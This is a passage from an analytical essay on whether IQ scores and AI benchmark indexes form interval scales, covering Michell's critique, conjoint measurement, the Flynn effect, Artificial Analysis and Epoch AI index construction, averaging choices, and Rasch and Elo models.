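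Even if g is one ability, the equation does not show that equal steps in g are equal differences in that ability. Analysts usually set g's standard deviation in the group to 1, but this only chooses the unit, which an interval scale allows. The bigger problem is that the equation assumes each test score rises linearly with g, and the test scores have already been through a conversion like the one above.

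If two subtests correlate at 0.56 and a publisher rescales both to the long-tailed curve, their correlation falls to 0.53, assuming the original scores were jointly normal. An analyst would still find a strong general factor, but the distances between people's scores on it would change. A common factor supports ranking people on one list instead of several, but it doesn't determine the sizes of the gaps between them.

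### Michell's objection

Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon, did not think it measured intelligence. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, cites a passage in which Binet wrote that intellectual qualities cannot be laid on top of one another as lengths can. His scale instead provided "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for Americans, underlined this phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it.

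Michell takes Binet to mean that intelligence is a "heterogeneous order", Michell's term for an attribute whose degrees can be ordered even though the differences between them are of different kinds. Michell suggests that prison security may be another example. One prison might be more secure than another because it has a higher wall, and a third more secure still because it has more guards. The three can be ranked, but it is hard to see how the higher wall and the extra guards could be equal steps. This is close to the weaker form of Georgescu-Roegen's condition, which also concerns the differences between levels.

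Michell distinguishes an attribute from the things that have it. Water changes from ice to liquid to steam as it warms, but these differences in kind belong to the water, not to temperature. Other substances melt and boil at other temperatures, while a difference in temperature is the same sort of thing everywhere. He believes that only attributes with uniform differences like these can be measured, and that as far as anyone knows, no psychological attribute has them.

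*Causal Rasch models* takes the opposite view of reading ability, suggesting that multiple-choice questions and written answers may be different instruments for the same ability, as different thermometers are for temperature. Researchers once assumed that the two formats must test different kinds of reading because they look so different. An instrument can also mix two attributes. For example, a mercury thermometer with an open top responds to air pressure as well as heat, and sealing the top removes the effect of air pressure. As in the reply to Georgescu-Roegen, the comparison with temperature shows only that the two formats could measure the same ability.

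Michell's most damaging charge is that psychometrics, the science of mental testing, accepts the hypothesis that its attributes are quantitative without seriously testing it. He made this charge in a 2000 article, where he also accused the field of disguising the omission and called the combination "pathological science". Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) replied in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. According to *What are we really measuring?*, psychologists have mostly ignored Michell's critique rather than refuted it.

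### Checking for equal steps without adding minds together

Michell also recommended a way to test the hypothesis. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published the theory of additive conjoint measurement, which applies where two things jointly affect a third. On a mental test, a person's chance of answering correctly depends on the person's ability and on how easy the question is. Heene (2013), in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, writes the hypothesis as

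P = f(A + B)

where P is the chance of success, A is ability, B can be read as the easiness of the question, and f is any function that preserves order. If the contributions of A and B add up in this way, and some further conditions hold, both can have interval scales. Nobody needs to combine two people into one, and nobody has to assume beforehand that equal differences in P are equal.

The evidence comes from a table of people by test questions. In this invented example, each row is a group of people, grouped by total score, and each entry is the percentage of that group who answer a question correctly.

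| Group | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Middle scorers | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| High scorers | 60% | 65% | 80% |

The simpler condition, single cancellation, requires the groups to come in the same order on every question and the questions to come in the same order for every group. The table meets this condition because the percentages rise down each column and along each row.

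Double cancellation is a check on the sizes of the steps. Low scorers do better on the medium question (35%) than middle scorers do on the hard one (30%). So the change from a hard question to a medium one more than makes up for the gap between low and middle scorers. Middle scorers do better on the easy question (70%) than high scorers do on the medium one (65%), so the change from medium to easy more than makes up for the gap between middle and high. The two changes together should then more than make up for the whole gap between low and high scorers:

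low + medium > middle + hard

middle + easy > high + medium

Adding the two lines and cancelling "middle" and "medium", which appear on both sides, leaves

low + easy > high + hard

Low scorers should therefore do better on the easy question than high scorers do on the hard one. But 55% of low scorers get the easy question right, while 60% of high scorers get the hard one right. No rescaling that keeps the percentages in the same order can fix this, because the argument used only their order, so ability and easiness cannot simply add up in this table.

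A table that passes both checks does not prove that the scale is interval, because the theory has other conditions. Student and Read explain in *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* (2025) that researchers concentrate on single and double cancellation because they can feasibly test these conditions with psychological data.

The test is also relevant to scores from item response theory, a family of statistical models that calculate the chance of each answer from an unobserved ability. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, notes that people claim equal intervals for these scores, but not for percentile ranks or ranks converted to a normal curve. He argues that the claim holds only if test-takers and questions have this additive structure, which is difficult to confirm.

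### Results on real tests

Observed percentages come from samples, so some tables will violate the conditions by chance. Student and Read give an example in which 72% of the people with a total score of 9 answer a question correctly, but only 69% of those with a score of 14 do. These percentages violate single cancellation, but with few people in each group, the difference might be due to chance. An early study of 490 people released on parole concluded that its data failed the conditions, but did not account for sampling error.

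Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved a method of checking the cancellation conditions that allows for sampling error. A computer draws 5,000 random three-by-three tables from the full results. It estimates the range of values each entry could have if the conditions held, given the sampling error, and counts how often the observed percentage falls outside that range. Domingue tested the method on simulated answers from 15,000 test-takers to 45 questions. Some of the simulations used the Rasch model, in which ability and difficulty combine additively by construction, so they showed how many violations to expect from chance alone.

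Domingue then applied the method to a reading test designed to have equal intervals. Student and Read report that the violation rate was more than twice that of similar data from the Rasch model, a poor result for a test that had a better chance of passing than most. The practical effects may be limited, however. In a dissertation of the same name, Domingue (2012) simulated how uneven scales would affect evaluations of schools and educational programmes, and found that the distortions were small.

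Student and Read tested whether the method works with smaller samples. They simulated 50-question tests that violated additivity because some questions separated strong from weak test-takers much more sharply than others. With 1,000 test-takers, the method detected the violation in 97% of the simulated datasets, and it wrongly rejected additivity in 3% of the datasets where it held. With 250 test-takers, it detected the violation in only 6%, so a small study that finds no violation is very weak evidence that additivity holds.

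Student and Read also tested 1,000 students' answers to 24 mathematics questions from the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test. The weighted violation rate was 8.1%. In 100 simulated datasets that matched these students and questions but obeyed the Rasch model, the rate averaged 5.4% and never exceeded 6.9%. They therefore rejected the claim that the Rasch model gives an interval scale for these answers.

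Neither of these is an IQ test, so the evidence about IQ is indirect. But a single school skill should be an easier case than general intelligence, which covers much more varied questions. Answers can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to the attribute, such as guessing. These sets of answers do not support equal steps by this method, but reading and mathematical ability may still have them.

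### Borsboom and Mellenbergh's reply

Borsboom and Mellenbergh accept part of Michell's charge. Classical test theory, the older approach to mental testing, defines a person's true score as the average they would get over endless independent repetitions of the same test. Nobody can carry out those repetitions, so no result could contradict the theory, and it applies to any test. Borsboom and Mellenbergh also agree that psychologists too often add up the answers and call the sum a measurement. Their defence does not cover traditional IQ, because it is such a sum, converted by a publisher to a rank and then to a position on a curve.

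Borsboom and Mellenbergh defend item response theory. Most of its models assume a quantitative attribute, but they also predict the pattern of answers, and analysts regularly reject a model when the pattern doesn't fit. When a model fails, the analyst can't tell from the failure which assumption was wrong. It could be the assumption that the attribute is quantitative, the assumed shape of the curve that links ability to success, or the assumption that only one ability is involved. They reply that scientists never test a hypothesis entirely on its own, and that this does not make science pathological.

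They also deny that a quantitative ability has to satisfy double cancellation. Very intelligent people might find one question harder than another because they think of a subtler answer than the one the tester wants, while everybody else finds it easier. Ability and easiness would then not combine additively, but the question could still be informative about an intelligence that really did come in equal steps.

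That is correct, so failing the test does not refute the hypothesis. But if a model's fit depends on several assumptions together, a good fit does not establish that the steps are equal either.

Heene doubts that psychologists are as willing to reject their models as Borsboom and Mellenbergh say. He complains that they drop questions that don't fit the model and rely on measures of fit that are too insensitive to detect most problems. The Swedish data support his second complaint, because the students' answers failed the cancellation check but looked acceptable on the fit statistics that researchers routinely use with the Rasch model.

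Another argument Heene takes from Michell is the "Rasch paradox", the seemingly strange result that removing error would make measurement impossible. In the Rasch model, people whose ability is just above a question's difficulty get it right slightly more than half the time, and people far above it almost always do. Researchers use these frequencies to estimate the distance between ability and difficulty. Without any randomness, everyone would pass every question below their level and fail every question above it, so the answers would show only the order.

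The paradox is not decisive. If a shaky balance tips the wrong way almost half the time, the two weights must be nearly equal. A perfectly steady balance would show only which is heavier, but the weights would still have masses. The paradox does show that the model gets its unit from the randomness. How often the balance tips the wrong way reveals the difference between two weights only if it shakes by the same amount under light and heavy loads. Someone would have to establish the same for the errors people make on mental tests, and psychologists have no good theory of what causes those errors.

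### What prediction can support

Binet added that "for the necessities of practice" his classification was equivalent to a measure. Many psychologists defend IQ in a similar way, by pointing out that it predicts things people care about. In 1996, a task force of the American Psychological Association put its correlation with school grades at about 0.5. Estimates for job performance used to be similar, but a 2022 reanalysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the figure to 0.31. Beaujean and colleagues add that IQ tests and school tests partly require the same skills, such as reading, so some of the correlation between them is to be expected.

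These correlations are useful for choosing between applicants, but they provide almost no evidence about whether equal differences in IQ are equal differences in intelligence. If a school outcome rises linearly with IQ and the correlation is 0.5, switching to the long-tailed scale would lower the correlation to 0.47. A researcher would hardly notice that change, yet the step from 115 to 130 would become 2.7 times the step from 85 to 100.

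A better argument would use an outcome to define the unit. Steps of 15 points would be equal for a given purpose if each brought the same improvement in the relevant outcome. But if every 15 points raised income by the same percentage, the gain in dollars would grow with IQ, so the steps would be equal only when gains were measured in percentages. Grades and job performance might each require another scale, which is the problem Joan Robinson had with her efficiency units.

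Psychologists may still know more than how people rank in intelligence. In *On Measurement Scales*, Larroulet Philippi (2021) argues that the distinction between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse for what researchers believe. One can reasonably be confident that the difference in intelligence between IQs of 70 and 100 is greater than the difference between 129 and 130, though a purely ordinal scale could not support that claim. This doesn't require believing that the difference between 85 and 100 equals the difference between 115 and 130. This intermediate position seems a fair description of what is known about IQ.

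### Rising scores and measurement invariance

Comparisons between groups raise another problem, because a test may not work in the same way for everyone. Psychologists call a test measurement invariant if people of equal ability have equal chances of each result, whatever group they belong to:

P(X = x | θ, v) = P(X = x | θ)

Here X is the answer or score, θ is ability, v is the group or the circumstances of the test, and the vertical bar means "given". Once we know a person's ability, knowing v should not change our prediction of X. A word problem about cricket would probably violate this if Finnish and English children took it, because Finnish children would get it wrong more often than equally able English children.

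A test can be invariant without being an interval measure. Replacing every θ with its cube would change the gaps between people of different ability, but people of equal ability would still have equal chances of answering an item correctly. Conversely, a test with equal steps within each group would not give comparable scores across groups if it favoured one of them.

In practice, researchers often check a version of the condition based on the equation for g, with a starting level τⱼ added for each subtest:

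xⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼg + eⱼ

Tests of measurement invariance check whether each subtest's intercept τⱼ and loading λⱼ are the same in both groups. If they are, and only g changes between two generations, rising by d, the average score on subtest j should rise by λⱼd, so subtests with similar loadings should show similar gains.

The best-known case is the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores across generations. In 1984 James Flynn collected studies in which the same people had taken both an older and a newer IQ test. They usually scored higher on the older one, which meant that the newer norm group had performed better than the older group. He calculated that Americans had gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978. The gain did not appear in published averages because publishers set the average back to 100 for each new norm group.

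Flynn reported in 1987 that young Dutch men had gained about 20 points in 30 years on a test of visual patterns. If scores follow a normal curve, a 20-point gain raises the share of people scoring above 150 on the old scale from 0.04% to 2.3%, a more than fiftyfold increase. Flynn argued that so many brilliant people should have produced a cultural renaissance, and he saw no sign of one. He concluded that the tests measured something only weakly connected to intelligence.

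The gains also varied widely between subtests. By Flynn's later figures, American children gained about 24 points between 1947 and 2002 on a subtest that asks what two things have in common, but only about 4 on vocabulary and 2 on arithmetic. All three depend strongly on g, so a rise in g alone would have lifted them by similar amounts. Flynn attributed the uneven gains to people becoming used to sorting the world into abstract categories. A modern child asked what dogs and rabbits have in common says that both are mammals, whereas someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits.

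Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested for invariance directly in their 2004 paper *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?* They compared generations in five sets of Dutch, Danish and Estonian data. The longest comparison was between Estonian schoolchildren of the 1930s and the 1990s. Models with the same loadings and starting levels for both generations did not fit the data adequately, and higher underlying abilities could not fully explain the gains. People with the same estimated ability scored differently on some subtests depending on when they were born. Greater familiarity with this kind of puzzle or a greater readiness to guess might cause that difference.

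The gains in particular skills may well be real, and getting better at abstract classification is an achievement even if arithmetic stays the same. But we cannot read the 14-point American gain as an amount of intelligence, because some of the change may come from how the questions work. Most uses of IQ only require ranking people of the same age who take the test in the same year, and a test can still do that if it is invariant between them.

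## Percentage scores and averages across benchmarks

AI testers usually report the share of tasks that a model passed, rather than fitting results to a normal curve as publishers of IQ tests do. Many then average these shares across several benchmarks to get one number. A passed task is at least something definite, so it looks like a better starting point than a rank.

### What a percentage counts

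According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a model attempts each of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science three times. An attempt passes only if it satisfies every automatic check for that task, and the score is the share of the 210 attempts that pass.

As a count of passed tasks, a percentage score is on a ratio scale. Zero means the model passed no tasks, and a model with 60% passed twice as often as a model with 30%. But the extra ability needed to gain another ten points depends on which tasks the designers chose.

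CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics problems. Artificial Analysis counts only 40 of them in its index, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. Suppose a company's January model solves 15 of the easier 30 problems and none of the harder 40. Its May model solves all of the easier problems and none of the harder ones. Its September model solves all of the easier problems and 15 of the harder ones.

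| Model | Easier 30 problems | All 70 problems | Harder 40 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| May | 100% | 43% | 0% |
| September | 100% | 64% | 38% |

Each upgrade raised the score on the full set by 15 problems. All the progress on the easier problems came in May, and all the progress on the harder ones came in September. All three columns are accurate counts of the same models' answers.

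The two zeros are a floor effect. The January and May models differ in ability, but the harder problems are too difficult for both. The two scores of 100% are a ceiling effect, which makes progress seem to stop because the test has no harder problems. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean zero ability at physics, and doubling a score doesn't mean doubling the ability. Between the floor and the ceiling, scores rise quickly as models reach levels of difficulty with many tasks and slowly at levels with few.

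The scoring rule also affects how large an improvement appears. GDP.pdf tests reasoning about long professional documents, with 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. Artificial Analysis uses the share of answers that meet every criterion as the main score, and also reports the average share of criteria met. Suppose a model has the same chance of meeting each of 13 criteria, independently of the others. If that chance rises from 80% to 85%, the share of perfect answers rises from 5% to 12%. If it rises from 90% to 95%, the share of perfect answers rises from 25% to 51%. Both improvements add five percentage points to the average share of criteria met, but the second adds about four times as much to the share of perfect answers. The share of perfect answers is more useful to someone who needs flawless work, while someone who will edit the draft anyway may prefer the average. Neither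 is obviously the right scale for the ability to understand documents.

### What makes up a point on an index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average:

Index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ)

where each s is a score between 0 and 1, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Dividing 1 by a component's weight gives the number of percentage points that a model must gain on it to raise the index by one point. The last column of the table converts this into tasks for version 5.0.1.

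| Component | What the model does | Weight | Gain worth one index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects | 15% | 133 rating points |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across several apps | 5% | 131 of 657 tasks |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning over long documents | 5% | 20 of 100 tasks |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 9 of 132 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Computing tasks in a terminal | 10% | 7 of 66 tasks |
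| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research in a terminal | 15% | 5 of 70 tasks |
| CritPt v2, harder problems | Research-level physics | 10% | 4 of 40 problems |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual questions | 10% | 300 of 3,000 questions |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Admitting ignorance instead of guessing wrongly | 5% | 20-point fall in hallucination rate |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% | 100 of 1,000 questions |

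AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its result is an Elo rating, calculated from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The company chose this range and may change it as models improve. If it had divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead in rating would count for twice as much, within those limits.

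So four physics problems count for as much in the index as 100 academic questions or 133 rating points. The index, which Georgescu-Roegen would have called a pseudo measure, is a reasonable summary, but treating an index point as a fixed amount of ability assumes that these gains are equal.

These exchange rates also change often. Artificial Analysis released nine versions of the index between January and November 2026, and all of the current benchmarks joined it, or replaced older editions, in September or October. When Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the science test GPQA Diamond in September because the best models had reached its ceiling, it said it had been holding back updates to keep the index stable. It had to choose between keeping a test that no longer separated the best models and replacing it, which would make earlier scores hard to compare.

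### From Argon to Carbon

At the end of October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The two models have the same token prices and cost almost the same per task, so Carbon probably didn't gain those points just by producing much more text.

The component scores in the announcement account for about 1.6 of the nine points. Carbon's AA-Briefcase rating rose by 126, which added 0.9 of a point to the index, and its accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose by 10 percentage points, which added one point. But its hallucination rate, the share of wrong guesses among the questions it didn't answer correctly, rose from 4% to 11%, which subtracted 0.35 of a point. The remaining components make up 70% of the index and must have contributed the other 7.4 points, so Carbon gained between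 10 and 11 percentage points on them on average.

The same nine-point rise could come from gaining nine percentage points on every component, or from gaining 60 on Terminal-Bench-Science and nothing elsewhere. Carbon also became more likely to guess wrongly, so the rise would be smaller for someone who cares mostly about whether a model admits what it doesn't know.

Scores from different versions of the index are even harder to compare. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored both Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. Four weeks later, on version 5, Artificial Analysis gave Argon 50 and Astra 57. The models and effort settings were the same, so the new tests and weighting created a gap nearly as large as the one between Argon and Carbon. The same changes may explain much of the wider open-weights gap.

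Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older Google model, scored 57 points when it took first place, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By September its score was 30. Argon's 53 was then 23 points higher, but below the older model's original 57.

Comparisons within version 5 are safer. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave Gemini 4 Neon 61 in November, one point more than Carbon. Carbon had scored nine points more than Argon, which was probably a larger improvement than Neon's because it would remain larger under most reasonable changes to the weights. The claim that it was nine times as large would be much harder to defend.

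### Two averages with different winners

Even after choosing the weights, someone has to choose a formula. Suppose model A scores 90 on a reading benchmark and 40 on a mathematics benchmark, while model B scores 70 and 58. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean puts A ahead:

A: (90 + 40) / 2 = 65

B: (70 + 58) / 2 = 64

The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product when there are two scores, puts B ahead:

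A: √(90 × 40) = 60

B: √(70 × 58) ≈ 63.7

A has the higher arithmetic mean, which depends on differences between scores, because its 20-point lead in reading is larger than B's 18-point lead in mathematics. B has the higher geometric mean, which depends on ratios, because its mathematics score is 1.45 times A's, while A's reading score is only 1.29 times B's.

The two formulas are valid under different assumptions about the benchmarks. Suppose the designers of the reading benchmark double its length by adding questions that neither model can answer. The reading scores fall to 45 and 35, and B now wins on the arithmetic mean, by 46.5 to 42.5. B still wins on the geometric mean, because halving both reading scores leaves their ratio unchanged.

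Suppose instead that the original reading questions are all true-or-false, so guessing would score 50. Counting only the points above that level changes the reading scores to 40 and 20. A still wins by one point on the arithmetic mean, 40 to 39, but it now also wins on the geometric mean, 40 to 34.1.

Comparing models by the arithmetic mean of their scores requires a point to be worth the same on every benchmark, though each benchmark's zero can be arbitrary. The geometric mean allows different units but requires a true zero on every benchmark. If the scores only rank the models, neither mean can settle which is better overall when model A leads on one benchmark and model B leads on the other. Floor effects make it doubtful that a score of zero means no ability, and no one has shown that a point on a reading benchmark is worth the same as a point on a mathematics benchmark.

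A specific use can determine which average is appropriate. If half of a firm's tasks are like the reading questions and half are like the mathematics questions, the arithmetic mean is the share of tasks that each model should complete, and the firm should choose A. If every job requires success on both a reading task and a mathematics task, and the two outcomes are independent, A completes 36% of jobs and B completes about 41%, so the firm should choose B. Each of these figures is the product of a model's two scores, so the geometric mean ranks the models in the same order.

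### Benchmarks as voters

Another approach is to drop the scores and keep only the order of the models on each benchmark. Each benchmark's ranking is then treated as a vote, and the votes are combined using rules from social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) proposed several such rules in *Vote'n'Rank* and found them more robust than the mean and able to handle missing scores. For models A and B, however, the vote is a tie.

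With three models, voting can go round in a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated measures of performance as the voters, using results for 23 language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. In formal logic, three of the models came in this order:

| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
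| 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two votes to one. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Averaging each model's places avoids circular rankings, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude 3 Opus down a place on speed and put GPT-3.5 ahead overall. Adding a model caused such a swap in 44 subjects.

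The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid every such problem. When there are at least three candidates, no rule can produce a consistent ranking from every possible set of votes and also meet three conditions. If all the voters prefer A to B, the ranking must put A above B. The order of A and B must depend only on how voters rank those two. No single voter may always decide the result.

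In 2024, Zhang and Hardt applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks and described a trade-off between the diversity of a benchmark suite and the stability of its rankings. If every benchmark ranks the models identically, any sensible rule will return that ranking, and adding a weak model won't disturb it, but one benchmark would have been enough. As benchmarks disagree more, it becomes more useful to have several, but irrelevant changes can also reorder the models more easily.

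Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting can give a consistent ranking of models even when the measures disagree. It does so if the models can be lined up, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure ranks models lower the further they are in either direction from its top-ranked model. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they tested.

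Their failure counts also need careful reading. A search found at least one circle in each of 51 subjects, which does not mean that most comparisons are circular. Speed and brevity often conflict with accuracy, but two tests of ability may agree much more.

An average of percentages avoids the Llama-2 problem, because adding a model doesn't change any other model's percentage. Keeping the scores has this advantage, but it requires the assumption about units. Adding a model can change existing Elo ratings, because they come from comparisons between models, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index.

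People can also be the voters. On some websites, users choose the better of two models' answers, and a statistical model turns their choices into one quality score per AI model. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) objects that this method assumes users want the same things. If 60% of users like short answers and 40% like long ones, the top three models might all give short answers, leaving the minority with nothing suitable to try. The paper looks for rankings that give large groups with shared tastes fair representation near the top.

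Voting can produce at most an order, and we can infer little about the gaps between models from even a very stable order. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how fast AI prices were falling after adjusting for quality, which he measured from benchmark results. He found a fall of 0.73 log points a year, which means prices roughly halved each year. He then excluded benchmarks whose questions the models might have seen in training. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998, but the distances between them changed enough to move the price estimate by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of its original size.

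### Weights for a stated purpose

A composite can be useful without measuring intelligence. Someone choosing between dozens of models can't study every benchmark, and Artificial Analysis presents its index as a summary that may not suit every use. It publishes the weights, so readers who disagree with them can change them. On version 5 of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. Opus scored 46% on FrontierCode to Astra's 42%, and 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science to Astra's 63%. A research group with no interest in software maintenance could move all of FrontierCode's weight to Terminal-Bench-Science. Opus would then gain about 2 points and Astra about 3.2, roughly enough to close the gap.

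A narrower purpose can also provide a reason for the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, with weights based on how often each capability comes up in that field's work. If every component were the share of tasks completed, such an index would estimate the share of the field's work that a model could do, and equal differences in score would represent equal amounts of that work. The finance index doesn't fully meet this condition, because 30% of it comes from AA-Briefcase, whose rating is not a share of tasks completed. Frequency also differs from importance, since one missed error in an audit may do more harm than a hundred badly formatted tables.

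An overall score is more useful when the category scores are published with it. Raschka's online gallery of model designs lists each model's overall score on the index alongside its scores in the index's four categories. Mistral Large 4's overall score of 26 combines about 41 for knowledge work, 19 for coding, 13 for science and 32 for general knowledge. An office that wants help with reports and a laboratory that wants help with experiments should judge this model differently.

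## Ability scores estimated by statistical models

Averaging percentages assumes that a point is worth the same on every benchmark. A statistician can instead use the pattern of results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Chess organisers and educational testers have used essentially the same method for decades.

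### Ratings from wins and losses

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described contests with a simple formula. If player A has strength u and player B has strength v, then

P(A beats B) = u / (u + v)

so a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. The Elo ratings used in chess, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, usually express the same idea in another form. If A's rating is R and B's is S,

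P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

Setting u = 10^(R/400) and v = 10^(S/400) turns the first formula into the second. A 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead gives a 64% chance. On this scale, the 126 points that Gemini 4 Carbon gained on AA-Briefcase would roughly double its odds against any rival.

A test question can take the place of one player. Someone who answers correctly beats the question, and someone who answers wrongly loses to it. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, is

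P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Apart from the names of the symbols, this differs from Elo's formula only in its unit. Because 10^(x/400) equals e^(x/173.7), one unit on the Rasch scale is about 174 Elo points.

### Equal and unequal discrimination

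The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds in the Rasch model gives

ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ − b

so one more unit of ability adds 1 to the log-odds on every question, easy or hard. If two people have abilities θ₁ and θ₂, their log-odds on any question differ by θ₂ − θ₁, because b drops out. One examiner could use easy questions and another hard ones, and apart from sampling error they would find the same gap. If the answers fit the Rasch model, equal differences in θ are therefore equal differences in the log-odds of success. This is a real interval scale, and it has the additive structure that the cancellation conditions test.

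Chess ratings are on a log-odds scale, but equal steps in log-odds need not be equal steps in ability. Three players rated 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800 are spaced 400 points apart. Their Bradley-Terry strengths are in the ratio 1 to 10 to 100, so on that scale the second gap is ten times the first. Both sets of numbers predict the same results. The games determine the players' odds, but they can't show whether equal steps in skill correspond to equal differences in rating or in strength.

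The unit also depends on the game. Luck decides more games of backgammon than of chess, so backgammon ratings would bunch closer together even if the players differed just as much in skill. Test questions vary in a similar way, and the two-parameter model allows for this by giving each question its own discrimination, α:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − b)))

The larger α is, the more steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The Rasch model is the special case in which α is the same for every question.

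Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example that uses whole benchmarks instead of questions. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty on Epoch's index (145.4) but different slopes.

| Model's score on the index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
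| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Moving from 145 to 150 on the index multiplies a model's odds of success by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI, so five points no longer correspond to a fixed change in log-odds. The order of difficulty also reverses, because WeirdML is easier for a model at 140 but ARC-AGI is easier for a model at 150. This violates single cancellation, so ability and easiness cannot combine additively.

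The ratio between two gaps is the same on both benchmarks. The steps from 140 to 145 and from 145 to 150 are equal to each other in log-odds on WeirdML, and also on ARC-AGI, because the slope cancels out. This assumes that the logistic curve, the S-shaped curve in all these formulas, is right for both benchmarks. If the slopes were equal, an analyst could check for additivity without choosing a curve.

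### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the two-parameter formula to benchmark scores:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), C is the model's capability (its latent ability), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They exclude models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

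The overlaps let us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1 and the older one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 12% on the older benchmark, which puts its capability at −2. A middle model scores 73% on that benchmark, which puts its capability at 1. It scores 12% on the newer benchmark, so the newer benchmark's difficulty must be 3. A new model that scores 50% on the newer benchmark has a capability of 3, five units above the old model. If the newer benchmark's slope were 2 instead, its difficulty would be 2 and the gap would shrink to four units.

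With real data, a computer has to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues had it find the values that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty can change the penalty but not the predictions. The same is true of multiplying them all by a positive number and dividing the slopes by it. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as on any interval scale. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

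They used an S-shaped (logistic) curve because they assumed that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with capability, except where a benchmark is too easy or too hard, and the curve is a smooth version of this. They therefore built equal steps into the model, in which any rise of ten percentage points near the middle of a given benchmark counts as the same gain in capability.

Ho and colleagues say it is unclear what a capability of 3 means, and suggest interpreting the units through familiar jumps, such as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI goes further in its FAQ on the index, calling the scale linear, so that in theory a 10-point rise should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index, but that a change in the slope of the trend does indicate faster or slower progress.

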